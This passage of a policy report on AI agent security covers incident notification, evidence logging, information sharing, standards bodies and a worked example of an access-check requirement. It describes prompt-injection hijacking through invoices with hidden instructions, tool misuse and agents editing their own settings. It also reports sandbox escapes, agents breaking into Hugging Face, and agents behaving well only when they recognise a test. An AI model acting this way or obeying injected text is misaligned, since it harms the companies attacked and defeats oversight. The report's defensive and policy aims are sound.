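The duty to notify affected people usually falls on the organisation that holds the data, regardless of who ran the agent. Under the GDPR, the wholesaler must tell its customers about the leak if it is likely to put them at high risk. If the agent developer discovers the leak first, it must tell the wholesaler without undue delay. US state laws divide these duties similarly for the kinds of data they cover. The Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer to tell affected users about an exploited vulnerability or severe incident and, where necessary, how they can protect themselves.

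These rules leave a gap when one company's agent breaks into another company. Hugging Face had duties to its own users, but no general rule in the US or the EU requires an agent's operator to warn the company the agent broke into. The October practices recommend coordinating with affected parties, but they are voluntary. In a TechRadar opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed.

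There is a good case for requiring operators to warn the victims when their agents break into systems, because the operator often has better evidence. After an ordinary break-in, the victim has to reconstruct what the intruder did from traces on its own machines, but an agent's operator may have a transcript of every command. A useful warning would list the times, the network addresses, the credentials the agent used and the data it copied, and state whether the operator has deleted its copies. The operator should send it as soon as it identifies the victim, so that the victim can replace any stolen credentials.

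### What evidence should a company keep?

A conventional log shows that the office assistant sent a file at 10:04. To find out why, an investigator also needs:

- the exact text that reached the model, with its source
- the model version, its instructions and its settings
- each tool call and the tool's reply
- the identity and credential behind each action
- the contents of the agent's memory before anyone cleaned it.

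Without the first item, nobody can tell a hijacking from a control incident. The model version matters because the developer may replace the model within weeks, and the new one may behave differently when given the same invoice. Even rerunning the old model may not reproduce the action.

These records are usually spread across several companies. The deployer has the mailbox logs, the agent developer has the record of tool calls, and the model developer may have the model's inputs and outputs. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026), an industry framework, separates the responsibilities of providers and consumers. A deployer could do the same in its contracts by specifying which records each company keeps, for how long, and how quickly it must hand them over.

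Companies have to do some of the work before an incident. Saul (2026), in *Incident Response Preparation AI Systems*, advises them to list each system's service accounts, API keys and delegation tokens and to map where its data flows. Saul runs the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers respond to incidents. He also recommends that companies decide in advance what they can isolate without stopping their operations. The wholesaler, for example, might confirm that it can cut off the assistant's payment key while staff pay urgent invoices by hand.

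The proposed CIRCIA rule would require organisations to keep logs, communications and technical evidence about a reported incident for two years. That helps only if the logs still exist when someone discovers the incident. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days can't investigate a false memory planted in an agent 40 days ago. Wiping a single-use machine after each task also destroys the evidence on it, so the logs need to be copied elsewhere while the agent is still running.

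### How organisations share information

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May 2026 workshop, distinguishes reporting from sharing. A report is a formal notice to a designated authority about a qualifying incident. Sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society to prevent future incidents.

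Companies in many sectors share incident information through an ISAC, an information sharing and analysis centre. A bank that finds a malicious invoice could send its ISAC the sender's address, the invoice's hidden text and the name of the agent it affected. The ISAC's analysts would check the report, remove the bank's name and warn the other members, who could then search their own mailboxes. A label on the warning shows how widely recipients may share it. Under the widely used Traffic Light Protocol, "red" restricts the warning to the people who received it, while "clear" allows anyone to share it. The October practices carry the "clear" label.

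If the ISAC's warning about an agent includes a copy of the hidden text, that text could also hijack members' AI tools that read the warning. The ISAC could send the text as an encoded file that only an isolated system opens.

National response teams work across sectors. In the EU, they receive NIS2 reports, help the affected organisation and alert other countries when an incident crosses borders. In the US, CISA collects voluntary reports and looks for links between incidents that seem separate. It also published a playbook of voluntary processes for sharing information about AI security (CISA, 2025).

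Incident databases are better for research than for urgent warnings. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, and the OECD's monitor rely largely on news reports, so they miss incidents that never become public. They also cover much more than security. In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) refers to a 2021 analysis of 169 incidents and lists discrimination and user error alongside backdoors and poisoned data. Researchers studying agents need to know what access each agent had and whether anyone had hijacked it, but a news story may include neither. The nonprofit MITRE runs a more confidential exchange where companies can submit incidents and receive anonymised data from others.

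### Does the US have an AI-ISAC?

The AI-ISAC does not appear to exist yet. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the AI Action Plan called for the Department of Homeland Security to set one up with NIST's AI centre and the White House cyber office. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in February 2026 CISA's Nick Andersen described the project as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date.

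In July, the White House set up a group in which leading AI developers and providers of essential services share vulnerabilities and avoid duplicating each other's work, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The group deals with flaws that AI finds in software, not harm done by agents. In August, an industry alliance that includes Nvidia announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, according to Muncaster's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (2026).

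IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues against building a new centre. IT-ISAC is the technology industry's ISAC, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its position is sensible. Existing centres have staff, members and rules on confidentiality, and companies share more readily with people they trust. But one attack on a popular agent could hit a bank, a hospital and a wholesaler in the same week, and three centres would each see only one of the cases. A small team that compares agent incidents across the existing ISACs could solve this without asking companies to join another organisation.

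### Why companies keep quiet

Johnson writes that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of sandbox escapes may have occurred in the summer of 2026. Companies have disclosed far fewer. Some escapes probably went unnoticed, but companies also have reasons not to report the ones they find.

The main reason for a company not to report an incident is that the report can become evidence in a lawsuit. California's lawsuit cites OpenAI's admission of how often it lost control of agents. Another company's lawyers could conclude that counting such events is risky. Customers may also leave a company that reports honestly for a competitor that has the same problems but doesn't report them.

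US law offers some protection to companies that report incidents. CISA can shield voluntary reports about critical infrastructure from public disclosure. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 limits companies' liability when they share certain threat information, but it will lapse on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). On 12 November, President Trump's AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks without fear of legal consequences, but it announced no new protection. The 2015 law covers "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures, and a company's account of how its own agent exceeded a task may not count as either.

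Under CIRCIA, authorities could not use a company's incident report as evidence in an enforcement action, though they could still investigate the incident by other means. Frank Balonis of the security company Kiteworks told Poireault that the protection does not extend to answers a company gives only after a subpoena, so companies would have a reason to report early. This limited protection is better than full immunity, which would let a careless operator escape liability by reporting the incident.

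Reports of near-misses could have stronger protection, because nobody was harmed. US aviation has worked this way since the 1970s. Pilots can report unintentional mistakes to NASA in confidence, and the regulator normally waives penalties if they report within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. Under a similar rule for agents, a company could report that its assistant had tried to make a forbidden payment, and other companies could check their own gateways before a similar attempt succeeded there.

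## How can security researchers and policy specialists work on recommendations together?

Security researchers can show how an agent fails, and policy specialists know which standard, contract or law could require a fix. Existing bodies already catalogue attacks on agents, write technical standards, agree on industry practice and campaign for researchers' legal protection, so the two groups don't need a new organisation to work together. But no single body takes a finding all the way from an experiment to a rule, so people have to carry it from one body to the next.

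### Catalogues of risks and attacks

OWASP is a nonprofit best known for its list of the most serious risks in web applications. In December 2025 its GenAI Security Project published a similar list for agents, the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, with contributions from more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners. John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list and heads AI security at the IT company Kainos, said in the announcement that the list's guidance is based on real attacks (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2025). In September 2026 the project released an Agent Control Standard and reported more than 30,000 members (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026).

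The top entry in the ranking is "Agent Goal Hijacking", in which poisoned input, such as an invoice with hidden instructions, makes an agent do harm with its legitimate tools and access, as *Policy Pulse* explains. The second entry is "Tool Misuse", in which an agent uses its tools in ways the designers never intended. The ranking helps a developer choose what to test first, but it doesn't measure how often each problem occurs.

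MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of the techniques attackers use against AI systems. ATLAS divides attacks into steps so that defenders can look for where best to interrupt them. According to *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026), from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, one project helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than ten countermeasures to ATLAS. ATLAS also moved to monthly releases and issued its first rapid report on a new threat.

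In February 2026, MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw to ATLAS and looked for recurring techniques. These included prompt injection, getting the agent to call a tool, and changing the agent's configuration. A recurring technique is a good candidate for a general rule, because blocking it would interrupt several different attacks. The finding about configuration, for example, supports a rule that agents must not be able to edit their own settings. On the investigation's web page, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation* (2026), MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense invites the whole AI security community to contribute.

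### Standards and industry practice

Other bodies write down what a secure product or organisation should do. They differ in who can take part and in how much they have written about agents.

| Body | Who takes part | Work relevant to agents |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | Anyone, but mostly engineers from technology companies | Draft standards on agent identity, including AIMS |
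| OpenID Foundation | Companies and individual identity specialists | Recommendations on short-lived tokens and separate agent identities |
| ISO/IEC | Experts from national standards bodies | ISO/IEC 42001, on how organisations manage AI, which is not specific to agents |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Design principles for agents and a framework for responding to AI incidents |
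| Frontier Model Forum | Large model developers | A reply to NIST that supports a fixed rule enforced outside the model |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Technology companies, under the Linux Foundation | Stewardship of the Model Context Protocol |

The right organization to publish a recommendation depends on what it covers. A new token format should go through the IETF, because services from many companies have to read the same token. A recommendation on how often staff should practise shutting down an agent doesn't need a shared format, so an industry group could publish it much sooner.

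Policy specialists may find the IETF easier to join than they expect. It has no membership fee, and anyone can comment on a draft through its mailing lists. But engineers can't do much with a comment that only calls for "accountability". They need to know, for example, whether an investigator must be able to name the person behind an agent or only the company.

### Who defends the researchers?

The Hacking Policy Council, whose members include Google, HackerOne and Bugcrowd, lobbies for laws that protect good-faith security research. The volunteer project disclose.io offers companies standard safe-harbour wording and publishes *Policy Pulse*. Their work affects whether researchers can test agents without legal risk.

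A British proposal shows why lawmakers need researchers to read their drafts. The government planned a legal defence for security research, but an analysis cited by *Policy Pulse* found that it would cover only about 300 of 69,600 professionals. To qualify, researchers would have to be UK nationals with a current charter from the UK Cyber Security Council. The defence would also cover only scanning, which excludes testing whether an agent reveals another user's email. A policy specialist might miss these limits and consider the draft a success.

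The same issue of *Policy Pulse* reports that the US Copyright Office accepted requests for research exemptions until 24 August 2026. This was the first round since the office turned down a wider exemption for AI research in 2024, so supporters could argue for it again. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also wants safe harbours to explicitly cover AI-assisted research.

### The 2025 workshop

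In 2025, the science philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, the policy research institute RAND and the security company Palo Alto Networks brought researchers together to go beyond listing concerns about AI agents and identify work to be done. The report *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) describes the participants as an international group of leading industrial and academic researchers. It acknowledges 12 contributors by name, including the computer scientist Dawn Song, and others who wished to remain anonymous.

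The workshop's three tracks covered agent architecture, measurement and evaluation, and the future of cyberattacks. The organisers sorted the results into ten security goals in three groups, with 38 suggested actions.

| Group of goals | Actions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protect agents from outside attackers | 15 | A list of each agent's components, so that companies can tell whether a flaw affects them |
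| Protect what the user has entrusted to an agent | 14 | Logs that the agent can't rewrite |
| Protect other people from malicious agents | 9 | Decoy systems that attract attacking agents and help identify them |

Of the 38 actions, 19 are labeled research needs, 16 engineering needs, 8 open problems, and 3 communication needs. These add up to 46 because 8 actions have two labels.

The labels are the most useful part for policy. Nichols and colleagues call tamper-proof logging an engineering need that requires no new techniques, so a government could require it in a contract today. They label separating data from instructions as both a research need and an open problem. Nobody knows how to comply with a law that required complete separation, but a funding agency could pay for work on the problem.

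Only three of the actions involve communication: learning from how companies guard against dishonest employees, agreeing on common tests of models' hacking skills, and sharing information about threats to AI. This is probably because the workshop concentrated on technical problems. The organisers set no priorities, and the report does not give the actions owners or deadlines. Policy specialists could help most with the questions the organisers left for later meetings, including which security tasks are critical but unlikely to make money, and which suit governments, universities, start-ups or large laboratories.

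### What happened to the proposals?

By late 2026, work had begun on several of the workshop's ideas, though unevenly.

| Proposal | Later work | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable agent identities | An IETF working group adopted the AIMS draft, and NIST began its own project | No finished standard |
| An open, secure way to connect agents and tools | Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation | Shared governance, but security still depends on each tool server |
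| Logs that agents can't rewrite | Cyber agencies from five countries recommended keeping logs out of agents' reach | Official advice, not a general requirement |
| Sharing information about AI threats | MITRE began monthly updates to ATLAS | A better catalogue, but apparently still no US AI-ISAC |
| Separation of data and instructions | Researchers built ZoneClaw for agents' memory | A promising prototype |
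| A standard environment for testing agents | Researchers and companies published more benchmarks | Results that are still hard to compare |

This doesn't show that the workshop caused any of the work. The report by Nichols and colleagues cites the Model Context Protocol and an earlier OWASP guide to agent threats, so both existed before it was finished. The workshop participants may simply have recognised what others were about to do.

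The last proposal, a realistic test environment that any agent developer could use, deserves more attention from policy specialists. Participants repeatedly asked for one because they couldn't compare defences without it. A single company has little reason to pay for a test that helps its competitors, but a government or a foundation could fund it, and standards writers could then refer to its results.

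### Cybersecurity or AI safety?

The cyber agencies treat agent security as part of cybersecurity, and most respondents to NIST's consultation wanted agent security to extend existing frameworks. Their best argument is that security teams already grant access, watch networks and respond to break-ins. If an agent copies a customer database, those teams must stop it whether the cause was an attacker, a bad instruction or the model's own plan. A separate field of "agent safety" could split this responsibility between two teams, and each might assume the other had withdrawn the agent's credentials.

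A conventional security review could also have caught the weaknesses behind the WorkOS leak and the Replit deletion, without any theory of how language models behave.

One reason to involve AI safety specialists is that some agent failures have no attacker. Methods that assume an attacker help less when an agent takes its task too far, behaves well only when it recognises a test, or coordinates with other agents in ways nobody planned. Nichols and colleagues add that operating systems control access to files and network ports but have no information about why an agent requests that access. In *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (Mackoul, 2026), the Computing Community Consortium, which represents computing researchers, describes agent security as in many ways "fundamentally different" from earlier cybersecurity and calls for stronger ties between researchers and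 security practitioners.

The Hugging Face break-in supports both sides. Hugging Face's security monitoring detected the intrusion, and its staff could respond without knowing which model was behind it. But it took AI evaluators to establish why the agents had attacked, which they did by reading the agents' reasoning. The motive suggests a remedy that no access rule would provide, which is to stop giving agents impossible tasks while rewarding only success.

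How security teams and AI safety specialists should divide the work depends largely on whether limits set by ordinary software will hold as agents improve. If they do, a company can contain an agent without understanding it, and security teams can do most of the work. If agents keep finding gaps, as they did twice in OpenAI's package store, testers need to know what a model is likely to try. It makes sense to leave security teams in charge, since someone must be able to cut off access at once, and to require AI safety expertise for tests and investigations of uninstructed behaviour. The agencies moved in this direction in October 2026, when they defined a control incident separately from a cybersecurity incident.

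Companies face the same question when they receive flaw reports. According to *Policy Pulse*, OpenAI has a "Safety Bug Bounty" separate from its security programme, with rewards of up to $20,000. The safety programme accepts reports of harmful actions by agents even when they don't count as traditional security flaws. This gives researchers a place to report safety findings, but a researcher with a case that fits both programmes has to guess which team should get it.

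A wholesaler with 80 employees has no AI safety specialist and perhaps one person responsible for security. Such companies have to rely on the expertise behind the agent developer's tests and default settings.

### Different words for the same attack

Four organisations could file the same malicious invoice under four names.

| Source of the label | Label | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Agent Goal Hijacking | The result, in which the agent pursues the attacker's goal |
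| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect LLM prompt injection | The attacker's method |
| CAISI | Agent hijacking | The attack as a whole |
| Common Weakness Enumeration, the catalogue behind CVE categories | Improper neutralization of input used for LLM prompting | The weakness in the software |

Someone who searches for one label can miss reports filed under the others. But requiring a single term would lose information, because a method, a weakness and a result are different things. For instance, an attacker can hijack an agent's goal by editing its settings, without using prompt injection.

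A table of equivalents would be more useful. OWASP has started one by linking its agent list to its list for language models and to a scoring system for AI flaws. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025), calls the result a "shared language". Anyone writing a recommendation can also describe the event in plain words, then add the catalogue labels so that others can find it.

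Policy terms cause similar trouble. Mackoul reports that the computing researchers asked NIST to set expectations for phrases such as "human-in-the-loop". One company could use that phrase to mean that a clerk approves each payment, and another to mean that a manager reads a weekly summary.

### Did the government tell CAISI to stop publishing?

Researchers and policy specialists both rely on public test results, so there was alarm over reports that CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, had been told to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models. On 26 June 2026, Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about the reports, citing a Wall Street Journal article of 9 June, and asked them to let CAISI publish as far as possible. *Policy Pulse* presented the directive as fact and linked it to an executive order of 2 June.

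The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* doesn't mention CAISI by name or instruct it to stop publishing. It directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, and to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". That could move important results out of public view.

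CAISI also continued to publish its work, releasing the findings of its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which it finished on 8 July (CAISI, 2026). NIST's list of the centre's work also includes a later item on GLM-5.3, the October incident practices and a November draft on evaluation methods. The results NIST published for Kimi K3, a Chinese model that CAISI tested with the UK's AI Security Institute, were detailed enough to show how many tasks the model completed at each stage of developing an attack.

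The centre therefore either never completely stopped publishing its research or later resumed. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, goes too far in saying that the centre "has stopped publishing its research".

A narrower restriction remains possible. NIST's list shows no evaluation devoted to an American model after June, but this is weak evidence because CAISI rarely published them before then either. In August, Representative Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Secretary why CAISI had reportedly been unable to publish assessments, while citing its July results for Kimi K3. He also complained that CAISI no longer reported whether Chinese models repeat propaganda or censor their answers. Public records can't settle whether officials privately told CAISI to withhold particular results.

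### Secrecy and weak institutions

Other parts of the government's testing are clearly secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released a voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), Hickok had already criticised the June order for its lack of transparency, while accepting that few people would object to its security aims on their own.

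Testers have good reasons to withhold a working attack, or the details of a test that developers could train their models to pass. Withholding the method and the overall result as well does more damage, because a standards writer can't base a requirement on a test they know nothing about except that it exists. Testers could publish what they tested, under which conditions and how often it failed, and share the attack itself only with the developers who have to fix the flaw.

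Unstable institutions make cooperation harder too. The Associated Press reports that the US centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next one resigned in July. By November the head of NIST was also acting director, and two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Some hope this arrangement will bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear political pressure on its findings. Outside researchers who had built a working relationship with one director had to start again twice in a few months.

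### Who is in the room?

Companies supply much of the evidence and labour behind recommendations on agents. Zenity, which sells security products for agents, worked with MITRE to add techniques from its own catalogue to ATLAS. OWASP's new sponsors in September 2026 included the security companies F5 and WitnessAI. These companies see real attacks, and the catalogues would cover less without their help. They also benefit when a catalogue emphasises problems their products address.

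The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims rest entirely on evaluations that AI companies produce themselves or buy from assessors they have chosen. "Entirely" is an overstatement, since university teams and government institutes also test models, but a company that chooses its assessor can still avoid the strictest one. The paper proposes a body to accredit and fund independent assessors.

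A working group can reduce this influence without excluding companies. Members can declare what they sell, and the group can ask for an independent test before it recommends a type of product.

Small developers and ordinary users are harder to involve because they lack time. If a group holds a two-hour call every fortnight, with two hours of reading for each, members spend 104 hours a year on it, or more than two and a half working weeks. A large company can assign this to an employee, but a volunteer who maintains an agent framework may have to give up evenings. Organisers could pay such people for a few hours to review a draft and answer specific questions, such as whether they could add a recommended control without hiring anyone. The group may learn more about users by watching five accounts clerks try an approval screen than by appointing one consumer representative to a committee.

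Standards are also slow to develop. An ISO/IEC standard commonly takes about three years, and an IETF draft expires after six months unless its authors replace it. MITRE, by contrast, updates ATLAS every month. Researchers and policy specialists can put the lasting requirement in the standard and keep the list of attacks to test in a separate document that they update often.

### From a finding to a requirement: an illustration

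The following example is invented, and no standards body has adopted it. It starts with the finding from *Agents of Chaos* that agents carried out requests from people who were not their owners.

The researchers first have to state what they found and how far it applies. Here, the weakness exists when several people can message the same agent, but nobody knows how common it is. Agent developers can say whether their customers run agents this way, and incident response teams can check for similar cases.

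Next, the group looks for a cause that someone can fix. Training a model to be more suspicious would help, but one agent in the study refused an impostor and then believed the same person in a new channel. The lasting problem was that no software outside the model checked who was asking. Security engineers and policy specialists could then draft this requirement together:

> Before an agent discloses private data, changes anything or sends a message, software outside the model must identify the account making the request. The software must use an identifier that the requester cannot change, and it must block the action unless the deployer allows that account to request it.

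The draft rule needs work before use. A small business might want its office assistant to tell suppliers, who are not its owners, whether their own invoices have been paid, so the deployer must be able to allow only that request. Sender addresses can be forged, so an email alone should not authorise a payment. In a group chat, the rule could limit the agent to data that every member may see. This is as much a policy choice as a technical one, because it protects privacy but makes the agent less helpful to a manager who shares a channel with junior staff.

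Nichols and colleagues describe the wider problem as an agent holding information that only some of its users may see. Once confidential information has become part of the model itself, they know of no robust solution except special secure hardware, which is often impractical. The practical way to meet this requirement is to check the requester's permissions before the data reaches the model.

Independent testers could then try ten protected actions, such as listing emails or changing a setting, in four ways:

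1. A stranger asks openly.
2. The stranger uses the owner's display name in a shared channel.
3. The stranger does the same in a new private channel.
4. The stranger gets a second agent to pass on the request.

Trying each combination 25 times takes 10 × 4 × 25 = 1,000 attempts. The agent passes if it performs none of the protected actions. If the attempts are independent, zero failures in 1,000 means that the true failure rate for these attacks is probably below 0.3%. The test doesn't measure how the agent handles a fifth kind of attack, so the testers should also give skilled attackers a few days to find one.

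An agent that refused every request would pass this test. The testers therefore also make 200 legitimate requests and require the agent to complete at least 190. They check the results in the records of the mail server and other tools.

The agent developer is responsible for building the check and switching it on by default, and the deployer is responsible for the list of who may request what. The developer has to fix the software if it lets a stranger through based on a display name, but the wholesaler is at fault if it gave every supplier access to the whole mailbox. The chat service supplies the permanent account number. The model developer has no duty under this rule, because the check must work even when someone manipulates the model.

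If the group published the requirement on 1 March 2027, it could set a review for 1 September. It would meet earlier if someone bypassed the check in a real incident, or if the IETF finished a standard for showing who an agent is acting for. At the review, researchers would repeat the test on current products, and deployers would report how often the check had blocked legitimate work. The list of attacks would lapse if nobody had updated it by then, but the requirement would stay in force because knowing who is giving an agent orders will still matter after any particular attack is obsolete.

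| Step | Who contributes | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| State the finding | Security researchers, agent developers, incident response teams | A description of the failure and its limits |
| Draft the requirement | Security engineers, policy specialists, small businesses and users | One rule with workable exceptions |
| Design and run the test | Independent testers, AI safety specialists | Pass marks, results and a list of attacks |
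| Assign responsibility | Policy specialists, lawyers, developers and deployers | A named party for each duty |
| Publish and review | A standards body or government agency, with all of the above | A dated version and a decision to keep or change it |

OWASP or MITRE could publish the failure in a catalogue within weeks. Independently, a government buyer could put the requirement into its next contract, and NIST could consider it for its agent overlays.

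The rule would not protect the office assistant from an invoice with hidden instructions. The clerk is allowed to request payments, so the check would approve the request, and the attack would begin only when the assistant read the invoice. Preventing this attack needs a separate requirement with a different test.
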